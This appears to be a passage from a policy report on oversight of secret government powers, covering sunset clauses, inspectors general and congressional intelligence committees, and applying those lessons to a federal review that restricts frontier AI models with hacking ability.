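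Without a new law, most Section 702 collection would have to stop in March. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, as it does for an ordinary FISA wiretap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court handles a few hundred such requests a year, and Section 702 has nearly 350,000 targets.

Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio urging that officials look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", draft an executive order to fill the gap. Presidents have done something similar with export controls.

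### The Export Administration Act

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress renewed the president's authority to control exports of civilian goods with possible military uses. Legislators gave the law an end date because they expected to revise the controls every few years. The law lapsed several times, with the longest gaps beginning in 1990, 1994 and 2001.

Export controls continued even when the law authorizing them lapsed. A 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president regulate foreign trade after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Each time the export law lapsed, the president declared an emergency, citing the lapse as part of the reason, and ordered the Commerce Department to keep enforcing the same regulations. From 1990 to 2018, the government ran the controls under these emergency powers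 for all but about two years.

Congress passed a renewal in 1990, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed it over sanctions that legislators had added. In September 2001 the Senate passed a new law by 85 votes to 14, but the House committees could not agree on one. Since the emergency powers kept the system running, legislators faced few consequences for failing to pass a law. Exporters who wanted looser rules and members who wanted tighter ones could both hold out for a better bill.

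The emergency itself had a yearly expiry date, but every August from 2002 to 2018 the president signed a short notice to continue it. Congress could have ended it by a joint resolution, but the president could veto that, so critics needed two-thirds of both chambers. The emergency law therefore returned to Congress the burden that the sunset clause was meant to put on the president.

Officials lost some enforcement power when the Act expired. The emergency law carried smaller fines until Congress raised them in 2007, and for years Commerce's investigators needed deputy marshal status to make arrests. The expiry had less effect on secrecy. A clause in the expired Act kept companies' license applications confidential, and in 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington let Commerce rely on it to refuse a nonprofit's FOIA request.

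In 2018, worried about China's access to advanced technology, Congress finally passed a replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, which has no end date. Commerce used an export-control letter to restrict Anthropic's two models in June 2026, and the power to send such letters no longer expires.

### A power that lapsed for good

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for the bulk collection of phone records, is the main example of a power that expired and has not been renewed. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 but allowed a narrower phone-records program until December 2019, then extended it by three months.

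As the deadline approached, the public learned that the narrower program had hardly worked. The NSA had shut it down in 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to. In February 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

The House passed a renewal in March, but Section 215 lapsed on the 15th, before the Senate voted. In May the Senate fell one vote short of the 60 it needed to protect Americans' web browsing records, then passed an amended bill by 80 to 16. Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped the bill, and Congress has not revived the power since. The FBI returned to the 1998 rules, which let it demand records only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

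The lapse limited the FBI less than it might seem, because the FBI could still use the old rules for any investigation that had begun before the deadline and could get many records by grand jury subpoena. The power's best-known use had also ended before Congress let it lapse.

### Have sunset clauses disappointed?

The law professor Emily Berman (2013) argues in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that expiry dates help bad counterterrorism laws pass and stay in force. Legislators who worry that a security law goes too far demand an end date, and then feel able to vote for it. But Congress rarely corrects the law when the date arrives, partly because the president dominates counterterrorism policy. Berman advises people who care about civil liberties to stop treating expiry dates as a solution.

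Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Section 215 kept an end date, and Congress renewed it for four years in 2011 even though Senator Ron Wyden warned during the debate that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of it. The government used that interpretation to justify its phone-records program.

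Others answer that deadlines work even when renewal is close to certain. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that they force Congress to legislate and its members to learn about the programs. It cites the 2015 law that ended bulk collection, arguing that without that June's deadline, the debate might have continued and the program might have survived. Lauenroth's *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (2025) points to a law with no end date, the authorization to use force that Congress passed after September 11, 2001. Presidents have since relied on it to fight groups that did not exist in 2001. Lauenroth thinks an end date would almost certainly have narrowed it over time.

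The 2015 vote offers evidence for both sides. The deadline explains why Congress voted that month, but legislators knew what they were voting on because of Snowden's leak, and a federal appeals court had ruled against the program three weeks earlier. In 2011 there was a deadline but no leak, and nothing changed.

When Berman wrote in 2013, Congress had just renewed Section 702 without amendment, and the evidence since then favors sunset clauses more. Senate support for Section 702 shrank at each vote, legislators attached more conditions, and in 2026 they let it lapse. The objection that sunset clauses help bad laws pass still stands, since nobody can know which laws would have failed without an end date. The history of export controls also suggests that an expiry date restrains a president only if no other power will do the same job, a limit that neither side stresses enough.

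### How a fixed AI threshold would age

Officials can revise the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 in secret whenever they like, but no expiry date obliges them to.

Suppose officials measure hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need, and set the threshold at one working day, which the best model can just reach. If that length doubles every four months, then a year later the best models can finish tasks of eight working days, and every developer less than a year behind the leaders has a covered model. Officials would have to review almost everything or stop taking the finding seriously.

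A fixed threshold can also become too strict as defenses improve. A model that was dangerous in June may be fairly harmless by December, once trusted partners have used their early access to fix weaknesses. The threshold can become too loose if a new model is good at a kind of attack the tests don't cover.

US limits on computer exports quickly became outdated. In 1996 American companies could sell computers capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China without a license. The limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. By 1999 ordinary computers were catching up, and Apple ran a television advertisement boasting that the government classed its new desktop computer as a weapon. Officials had raised the limit to 190,000 million by 2002. Congress had required them to wait 180 days before each increase took effect, but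 had to shorten the wait to 60 days.

### Ninety days, one year or four years?

The table shows how many renewals a four-year restriction would need under each term, and how far the best models would advance between decisions.

| Term | Renewals in four years | Growth per term if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth per term if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
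| One year | 3 | 8 times | 2 times |
| Four years | 0 | 4,096 times | 16 times |

Four years is too long to restrict one model, even on the slower assumption, because a wrongly restricted developer would have nothing left to sell by the end. A year is little better for a company whose rivals release new models every few months.

A 90-day term suits the market because some experts put the best Chinese models about that far behind the American ones. After 90 days, a restriction on an American model may no longer keep the ability from anyone. But if officials repeated the whole 30-day review at each renewal, they would spend a third of every term on it. Renewal reviews should be narrower, and could check whether a model already on sale has the same ability and whether the partners have fixed the problems they found.

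Short terms do not prevent routine approval, which is the harder problem. The FISA court signed 90-day renewals of the phone-records program for seven years without a full opinion on its legality, and renewing the program was always easier than stopping it. An official reviewing an AI restriction would also find renewal easier, because the official could be blamed for a disaster that followed lifting the restriction, while renewing it hurts only the developer.

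So who renews a restriction matters more than how often it must be renewed. The agency might be allowed to renew it once by itself, after which it would lapse unless a judge who had heard from the developer agreed to extend it. That would allow six months for a real emergency and let an outsider decide on any extension before restriction became routine.

The threshold could expire after a year. Officials would then have to issue a new one, even if they kept the same number, and explain their choice to Congress. They could publish the old threshold once they replaced it, unless it would reveal too much about the new one. Keeping it secret for the default ten years makes little sense, because it is out of date after a year.

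A term as long as four years suits only the power itself, and only Congress can impose that limit effectively. A president who put an end date in an executive order could extend it with a signature, as presidents did every August with the export emergency. But Congress can't vote every 90 days. In the second half of April 2026 it went through five versions of a Section 702 renewal and ended with a six-week extension. The date should fall well after an election, say in the spring of a new Congress's first year, so that nobody has a reason to rush the vote before new members take office.

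A law like that would need two more clauses. One would bar presidents from using emergency powers or the permanent export law to continue the restrictions after a lapse. Otherwise, the restrictions could continue despite the sunset. The other would settle what happens to restrictions already in force when the law lapses. If they ran to their own expiry, as Section 702 orders do, the 90-day term would end them all within 90 days of the lapse.

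An expiry date is riskier for AI than for surveillance in one respect. If Congress accidentally lets a surveillance power lapse, it can restore the power the next week, having lost a week of intelligence. If a restriction accidentally lapses on a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, the developer could release them before the restriction is restored, and nobody could get them back. For those models, a judge could keep the restriction in place for a few weeks while deciding a late request, and the agency would have to explain why it was late. An accidental lapse does much less harm when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it.

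## What can inspectors general do about a secret program?

Legislators deciding whether to renew a secret power need to know how officials have used it, and those officials are not the best source. An inspector general works inside an agency, can read its files, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Justice Department's inspector general twice found serious errors that judges and congressional committees had missed in the FBI's use of secret powers.

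### How the office works

Congress created the office of inspector general in 1978, after Watergate. The law entitles inspectors general to all of their agency's records, and their staff have clearances, so they can read files that no outside auditor would see. They choose their own investigations and can subpoena documents. Twice a year they report to the agency head, who must pass the report to Congress. If they report a particularly serious problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days.

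They can't order anyone to do anything. They recommend changes, refer possible crimes to prosecutors and rely on embarrassment for the rest.

Agencies have sometimes resisted giving inspectors general access to records. Starting in 2010, the FBI argued that other laws barred the Justice Department's inspector general from seeing some wiretap, grand jury and credit records, and in 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel partly agreed. Congress settled the dispute in 2016, and agencies can now refuse access only when a statute expressly limits an inspector general's access.

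The heads of the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the CIA can also halt an inquiry that would involve intelligence or other national security matters. They must give reasons, and Congress must hear about the halt, usually within about a month, so legislators at least learn that there was something to investigate.

An administration can also stop an inquiry by refusing clearances. In 2006 President Bush refused them to the staff of a different Justice Department watchdog, the Office of Professional Responsibility, which wanted to investigate the lawyers who had advised on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The staff got their clearances more than a year later, under a new attorney general. Even a right to see every file doesn't help an inspector general who doesn't know a program exists. The NSA's own inspector general learned of the surveillance only in August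 2002, ten months after it began.

### The 2007 review of national security letters

A national security letter is a demand from the FBI for a customer's phone, bank or credit records. No judge approves it, and the company usually has to keep it secret from the customer. After September 11, Congress passed a law that made the letters much easier to issue. In April 2005, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told senators that there had been no verified case of civil liberties abuse under the law. When Congress renewed it in 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to check how the FBI had used the letters.

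Fine's staff went to four FBI field offices and read 77 investigation files containing 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. They compared each letter with the rules, and then with the FBI's central database. They reported in March 2007:

- In 17 of the 77 files, they found possible violations that the FBI had not reported. There were 22 in all. The whole FBI, with 56 field offices, had identified only 26 over the same three years.
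- The files contained about 17 percent more letters than the database had recorded for them, so the totals that the FBI had given Congress were too low.
- One headquarters unit had sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had asked for a subpoena.

Fine found no sign of criminal misconduct. Agents had misunderstood the rules, and supervisors had not checked their work. Congress's committees had relied on the FBI's own counts to oversee the letters, and those counts could show a rise in use but not whether a given letter was lawful. Courts saw almost none of the letters because people did not know the FBI had taken their records.

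The FBI then banned exigent letters, built a new system for issuing and counting national security letters, and set up a compliance office. Justice Department lawyers began regular inspections of field offices. Fine reported on the subject again in 2008 and 2010. The 2010 report described how phone company employees stationed in FBI offices had handed over records in response to emails and sticky notes. Congress left the power to issue national security letters largely unchanged until 2015.

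### The Carter Page applications and the wider audit

In 2016 and 2017, four FISA court judges in turn approved wiretaps on Carter Page, the former Trump campaign adviser. The House Intelligence Committee examined the matter, and in early 2018 its Republicans published a memo accusing the FBI of misleading the court, while its Democrats published one denying it.

Fine's successor, Michael Horowitz, spent about 20 months on the question. His team examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 people. In December 2019 they reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications, seven in the first. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had given another agency information about contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it said Page had not been a source for that agency. The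 lawyer later pleaded guilty.

Horowitz also rejected part of the Republican case, so each party's memo would have misled readers about something important. He found that the FBI had a sufficient reason to open its investigation, and he found no evidence that political bias had led to that decision.

The team then asked whether the Page case was typical. Since 2001 the FBI had required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every fact in a FISA application. Horowitz's auditors selected 29 applications from eight field offices, covering five years. They reported in March 2020 that the FBI couldn't find the files for four applications. All of the other 25 had apparent errors or unsupported facts, about 20 per application on average. In the final audit in 2021, they found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

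The Justice Department rechecked the 29 applications and told the court it had found about 200 errors. It considered only two material and thought neither undermined the case for surveillance. The department was reviewing its own applications, but if it was right, FBI agents were often careless with files and the Page applications were unusually bad.

The FISA court's presiding judge publicly ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent similar errors in future applications. The Justice Department conceded that at least two of the four orders to surveil Carter Page had lacked a sufficient basis. The FBI announced more than 40 corrective steps, and the court temporarily barred agents facing discipline over FISA work from preparing applications.

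The judges had read only the applications, which were persuasive but incomplete, while the auditors compared the applications with the files. Reviewers at the FBI and the department had also done this and found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications they checked, but FBI headquarters had not looked for a pattern in their reports. Inspectors general add little if they just repeat an internal check, but these two had staff who could read everything, and they published the result.

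### The dismissals of January 2025

A president can remove an inspector general but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice. In April 2020 President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community inspector general who had forwarded the Ukraine whistleblower complaint. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring detailed, case-specific reasons for any removal.

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office fired 17 inspectors general, by the count in the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. Its two-sentence email cited "changing priorities". The agencies then cut off the inspectors general's access to buildings, networks and devices, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Trump had not given Congress notice or case-specific reasons.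 The top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for both, and eight months later had apparently received no reply, CBS News reported.

Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued. The lead plaintiff, Robert Storch, had been inspector general of the Defense Department and, before that, of the NSA. The government's lawyers argued that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the law puts the notice rule and the removal power in separate sentences (AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*).

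On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act but refused to reinstate any of the eight inspectors general. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days of work was not an irreparable harm. Even if they got their jobs back, Trump could notify Congress and dismiss them again a month later. Reyes left open whether they were owed anything else, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one. In July 2026 the two sides were preparing to argue the remaining issues.

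So the notice rule gives Congress a month to object if the president obeys it, but a court may offer no useful remedy if the president doesn't. The firings may do more harm through their effect on the inspectors general who remain. Those at the Justice Department and Homeland Security kept their jobs in January 2025, but every inspector general now knows that a president can dismiss them by email.

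In a related case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026 that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove the commissioners. The justices didn't decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that a district judge upheld such protections in the first case after the ruling. Inspectors general may count as inferior officers because they work under the general supervision of their agency heads. The requirement to give notice and reasons is also a milder restraint than a ban on removal without cause. It has a fair chance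 of surviving, though a month's delay may not help much.

### Intelligence watchdogs and the oversight board

The inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole retired in January 2025, and the Senate didn't confirm a successor until October. In the meantime a whistleblower filed a classified complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It reached the leaders of Congress in February 2026, more than eight months later. By law, a complaint that the inspector general finds urgent and credible should reach Congress in about three weeks. The acting inspector general had not found the allegations credible, and officials said they had needed time to work out how to share such highly classified material. Even if those reasons are valid, a whistleblower who wants Congress to judge a complaint for itself may have to wait months.

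Funding is another weak point. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports all the inspectors general, and several of their websites went offline for a time.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has fared worse. It reviews counterterrorism programs across agencies and advises the president and Congress, and its reports on the phone-records programs did much to discredit them. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democratic members. The board needs at least three active members to do its work (EPIC 2025).

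Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Their judge was Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's violations on the FISA court in 2009. Walton declared the firings void in May 2025, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Six weeks later, three appeals judges let the removals stand while the government appealed. They explained in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2025) that Congress had written nothing about removal into the board's statute, and that courts infer protection from removal only for bodies that decide cases, which the board doesn't do. They answered the objection that the board would lose its quorum by noting that the Supreme Court had allowed similar removals despite the same argument.

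The court then put the appeal on hold pending *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In mid-November 2026, James was still urging the judges to side with the fired members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026). LeBlanc has warned that the damage extends abroad, because an agreement on moving Europeans' personal data to the United States relied heavily on the board's independent reports (Just Security).

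The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the ways Congress can still check an agency that the president controls, since an agency without enough members can't act. But when the agency is a watchdog, a quorum rule works against Congress, because a president can block a report by removing members until nobody has the authority to write one. Any board set up to review AI restrictions should therefore be able to publish with a single member, or let its staff publish.

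Even after *Slaughter*, Congress may be able to protect a board's members from removal if the board only reads files and writes reports and the law explicitly protects them. The Supreme Court was concerned with agencies that make rules for private parties, judge them or sue them, and such a board does none of these things. A board that could lift or extend restrictions on a company's model would be much harder to protect. That is a reason to keep the job of inspecting an AI program separate from the job of deciding cases.

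### Who could inspect the AI review?

Executive Order 14409, which created the review of frontier AI models, names no inspector general. Existing inspectors general can investigate the review without being named, but the order splits the work among so many offices that each inspector general could see only part of it.

| Office | Its part in the review | Inspector general | Can the department head halt an inquiry? |
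|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the tests and threshold; its director decides which models are covered | The NSA's own and the Defense Department's | Yes, the Defense Department's |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the voluntary framework; leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury's | Yes |
| Homeland Security | Helps design the tests and the framework; advises on which models are covered | Homeland Security's | Yes |
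| Commerce | Advises on the design; houses the federal AI testing center and the export-control office | Commerce's | No |
| White House cyber and science offices | Advise on the design and on which models are covered | None | There is no inspector general to halt |

The NSA's inspector general is best placed to check a finding, because the agency's files should contain the tasks, the scores and the director's reasons. But those files may contain little about how officials chose the trusted partners. The post has some standing, since the Senate has had to confirm its holder since 2014.

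Those records seem to be in the White House, since the labs' customer lists went to the cyber director's office. If officials there favored one lab's customers, no inspector general would have a clear right to read the records. The three department heads whom Trump put in charge are also among the few people who can halt an inspector general's inquiry.

In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the Defense and Justice departments, the NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to jointly examine President Bush's secret surveillance program, which was spread across several agencies. Their public report of July 2009 criticized officials for relying on a single Justice Department lawyer for the early legal opinions. Several former officials, including that lawyer, refused to be interviewed, and the inspectors general had no power to make them talk.

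### The testing center moves closer to the White House

The federal AI testing center is in the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

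An earlier Reuters story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cited The Information in October in describing a more formal move, in which three senior officials of the center would go to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

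Critics told the Associated Press they feared the center's findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April its director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been filling in.

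Neither side mentions how the move affects inspection. While staff report to the Commerce Department, its inspector general can ask who told them to change a test or drop a finding, and the commerce secretary has no special power to stop the inquiry. If instructions come informally from the White House, no inspector general oversees the person giving them, and the Commerce inspector general may find no written record.

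The center's published reports offered some protection because anyone could compare its findings with its methods, but it has stopped publishing reports. In June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let it publish again as far as possible. He noted in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that its reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This is a strong argument for publishing even for someone who cares only about national security, because American companies can't avoid a flaw that the government has found but not announced.

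### What an audit would involve

The Justice Department's audits suggest a way to check whether the NSA's director judged a model correctly. FBI auditors had to settle for 29 applications out of thousands, but there are so few frontier models that an inspector general could check every finding. The work might go like this:

1. Break the written finding into separate factual claims, such as "the model broke into the test network without help".
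2. Match each claim to the log of a test, including the tools the model had and the number of attempts.
3. Rerun some of the tests, with staff who don't know the original scores.
4. Compare the treatment of models with similar scores, to see whether officials held one company to a stricter standard.
5. Check whether anyone changed the threshold, when, and whether a particular company's model was then under review.

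Ordinary auditors could do the fourth and fifth steps and most of the first. The other steps need people who have built hacking tests and run large models, and a statistician who can judge whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. They also need secure computers and the version of the model that was tested, which the developer would have to keep available. One team of perhaps ten people could serve all the inspectors general, which makes more sense than five offices competing with AI companies for the same few experts. The team shouldn't borrow staff from the NSA or the testing center, because it would be checking their work.

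Without such people, an audit might confirm only that the paperwork was in order, and a finding with complete paperwork can still be wrong if the test was badly designed. The NSA's 2009 troubles with its own phone database are a reason to be cautious about trusting an agency's account of its systems.

### What a law would have to say

Congress should order the audit and set a date for it, as it did with the national security letters. Inspectors general already have a right to see most of these files, but they choose what to audit, and one who fears dismissal can easily choose another subject. A first report within six months and another every year would suit the pace of AI development. The report could go to the congressional intelligence and commerce committees, with a public version that leaves out the test tasks and scores.

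The law should make one inspector general, probably the NSA's, responsible for the whole report and require the others to cooperate. It should also give that inspector general access to the White House cyber and science offices for this program. Presidents would resist, and could claim privilege over advice they receive. But Congress created both offices by statute and the Senate confirms their directors, so the offices are not quite the president's private staff. If this fails, Congress could require an agency official to make every decision about a model or a trusted partner, and to keep a record of any instruction from the White House.

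It should also plan for interference. A department head who halts the audit should have to tell Congress within seven days, as the CIA's director already must. If the president dismisses the inspector general, the deputy should take over automatically, and the report's deadline should stay the same. Neither rule limits whom the president can remove, so *Slaughter* poses little threat to them.

Developers should also be able to complain to the inspector general. If a company thought the NSA had misjudged its model, the inspector general could check the finding against the logs and tell the company whether its complaint had merit, without revealing the test. The agency could ignore that conclusion, since inspectors general can only make recommendations, and the company would then have to go to court to get the restriction lifted.

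## How well have legislators with access to secrets overseen them?

Unlike inspectors general, members of Congress can rewrite the law behind a secret program or cut off its funding, but only if enough of them know what officials are doing. Since 1946 Congress has tried three ways of finding out. It put one committee in charge of all nuclear matters, created two committees for the intelligence agencies, and required the Pentagon to report on its most secret weapons.

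### Who in Congress can see a secret?

Daniel Schuman, an expert on Congress, explains in the interview *Can Congress Access Classified Information?* that members of Congress don't need security clearances because they are constitutional officers. Representatives swear once per Congress not to disclose classified information, but senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

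Legislators' staff do need clearances and must sign nondisclosure agreements. A representative can have only two cleared people in the office, and neither may see Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers much of what agencies know about intelligence sources and methods. Senators usually get two as well. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group POGO, reports that most members had no staff with Top Secret clearance for that category. So a legislator who reads a file on code breaking often can't ask a trusted adviser what it means.

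A member of Congress has no automatic right to see a particular file. The House Intelligence Committee can refuse a colleague's request, offer a briefing instead, or let the colleague read the file without taking notes. The executive branch can also ask the committee to limit access.

Access is narrowest for covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that the government doesn't acknowledge. The president normally reports these to both intelligence committees. Since 1980, however, presidents have been able in extraordinary circumstances to tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. Congress tightened the conditions for doing so in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The president must now give written reasons for telling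 only the eight and, within 180 days, either give every member of both committees access or explain to them all why access has to stay restricted.

The eight can object in private but can't veto an operation. Critics point out that they can't take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with their committees. They could urge their colleagues to cut off an operation's funding, but would first have to tell them what the money was for.

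### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Nine senators and nine representatives sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 along with the Atomic Energy Commission. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its work. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to give the committee any nuclear information it requested.

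The committee could also write law, unlike any other permanent joint committee in modern times. All atomic energy bills went to its members, who usually sent identical reports to both chambers. If the House and Senate still disagreed, members of the same committee settled the differences. The committee averaged about 20 staff, when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks.

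From 1951 the commission had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days, so that Congress could block them. These included decisions to share nuclear secrets with other countries and, later, some classification decisions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions in this way, so a new committee could not have this power.

The committee was unusually strong because it learned of decisions while officials were still making them. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* quotes one observer who credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1950s its senators confirmed John McCone as commission chairman only after he assured them that he shared their ideas about how to run the agency.

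Other legislators knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but learned how many nuclear weapons the country had only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. A White House file from 1974, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, records that many members of Congress felt poorly informed on nuclear matters. They mostly followed the Joint Committee because few knew enough to challenge it.

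The committee's members wanted more nuclear power and more nuclear weapons, and so did the agency they oversaw, so they were less critical than their access allowed. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that the line between the committee's decisions and the commission's was "shadowy and blurred". Symington was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear submarine program. The committee also did little about the reach of nuclear secrecy, even after the attorney general suggested in 1947 that the Atomic Energy Act needed clearer wording.

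By the early 1970s, people worried about reactor safety were asking why one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the agency in 1974, and the House gave another committee a share of the oversight. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then, some of the committee's own members had doubts about nuclear power. Congress voted to abolish the committee in August 1977, and the act became law that September. Other committees inherited its right to be kept informed, under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*.

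### The intelligence committees

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigators exposed the surveillance abuses that also led to the FISA court. The president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed", the same words Congress used for the atomic commission. Unlike the Joint Committee, the intelligence committees share jurisdiction over intelligence with the committees on the armed services, the courts and spending.

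Legislators' access to secrets depends on the president's good faith. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Congress tightened the reporting rules in 1991.

The Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects shows that legislators with good access and enough staff can investigate a secret program thoroughly. The committee's staff spent more than five years on it, examined over six million pages and concluded that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House about how well its methods worked. CIA employees improperly searched computers that the staff were using. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, almost six years after President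 Obama had ended the program and too late to protect any detainee. Most of the full report is still classified.

### Secret aircraft and the reporting law

A special access program limits who may know about it more strictly than ordinary Top Secret work does. The Pentagon put stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, under such controls from the late 1970s. Collier (2026) writes in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* that only eight members of Congress, from the armed services and defense spending committees, knew of the programs.

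The B-2 bomber was too expensive to be kept so secret. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot, warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hiding its cost was eroding support in Congress. In 1986 Les Aspin, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, and its senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, accepted that some programs had to stay secret but asked for "the most basic numbers" on the bomber. Weinberger released some of the figures, expecting that he would eventually have to.

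In the defense act for 1988 and 1989, Congress required more disclosure about the B-2 while keeping some of its features classified. It also passed a general reporting law for special access programs, which is still in force. Each year the Pentagon must send the armed services and defense spending committees a description of each program, its main milestones, its costs so far and its expected total cost. It must also notify them at least 30 days before starting a new program. The defense secretary can keep a very sensitive program out of the report, but must then inform the chair and senior minority member of each of the four committees, again eight people.

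Legislators argued about the price in public once they could. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 bombers and ended up with about 20, at over $2 billion each. The end of the Cold War probably did more than the reporting law to shrink the order, but the law made the cost hard to ignore.

Cost reports also depend on what managers admit. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney defended the Navy's A-12, a secret stealth attack plane, before Congress. Within weeks its contractors conceded that they couldn't build it on the agreed terms, and Cheney canceled it in January 1991.

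### Who knew about the phone records?

The NSA's bulk collection of phone records is a hard test of these arrangements, because Congress twice renewed the law behind it while the program was secret. In the years when the program rested on President Bush's authority alone, officials briefed a handful of legislators. A 2009 joint report by inspectors general counted 17 briefings on Bush's wider surveillance program before the press exposed part of it in December 2005.

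Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Intelligence Committee's vice chair, was one of those briefed. In July 2003 he sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, because he could not consult staff or a lawyer, he could not evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure offices to prove that he had objected, but the program continued.

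Officials were probably not entitled to restrict the briefings so tightly. In 2009 Dennis Blair, President Obama's choice for director of national intelligence, told the Senate committee that the surveillance program was not a covert action and so did not qualify for briefings limited to the Gang of Eight, according to Secrecy News, a publication of the Federation of American Scientists.

By the time of the two renewals, the full intelligence committees knew about the phone records program. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent them a short classified paper on it and asked them to let every member of Congress read the paper. Both committees invited their colleagues to do so in a secure room before the February 2010 vote. Officials sent an updated paper in early 2011, before the next vote. The Senate committee invited senators to read it, but the House committee did not extend the offer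 to representatives, so dozens of new ones voted without seeing it. The House committee later pointed out that members could have attended classified briefings.

A senator who read the paper could not describe it in the debate. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which let Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record in 1971. But their chamber can punish them, for example by removing them from the committee that gives them access.

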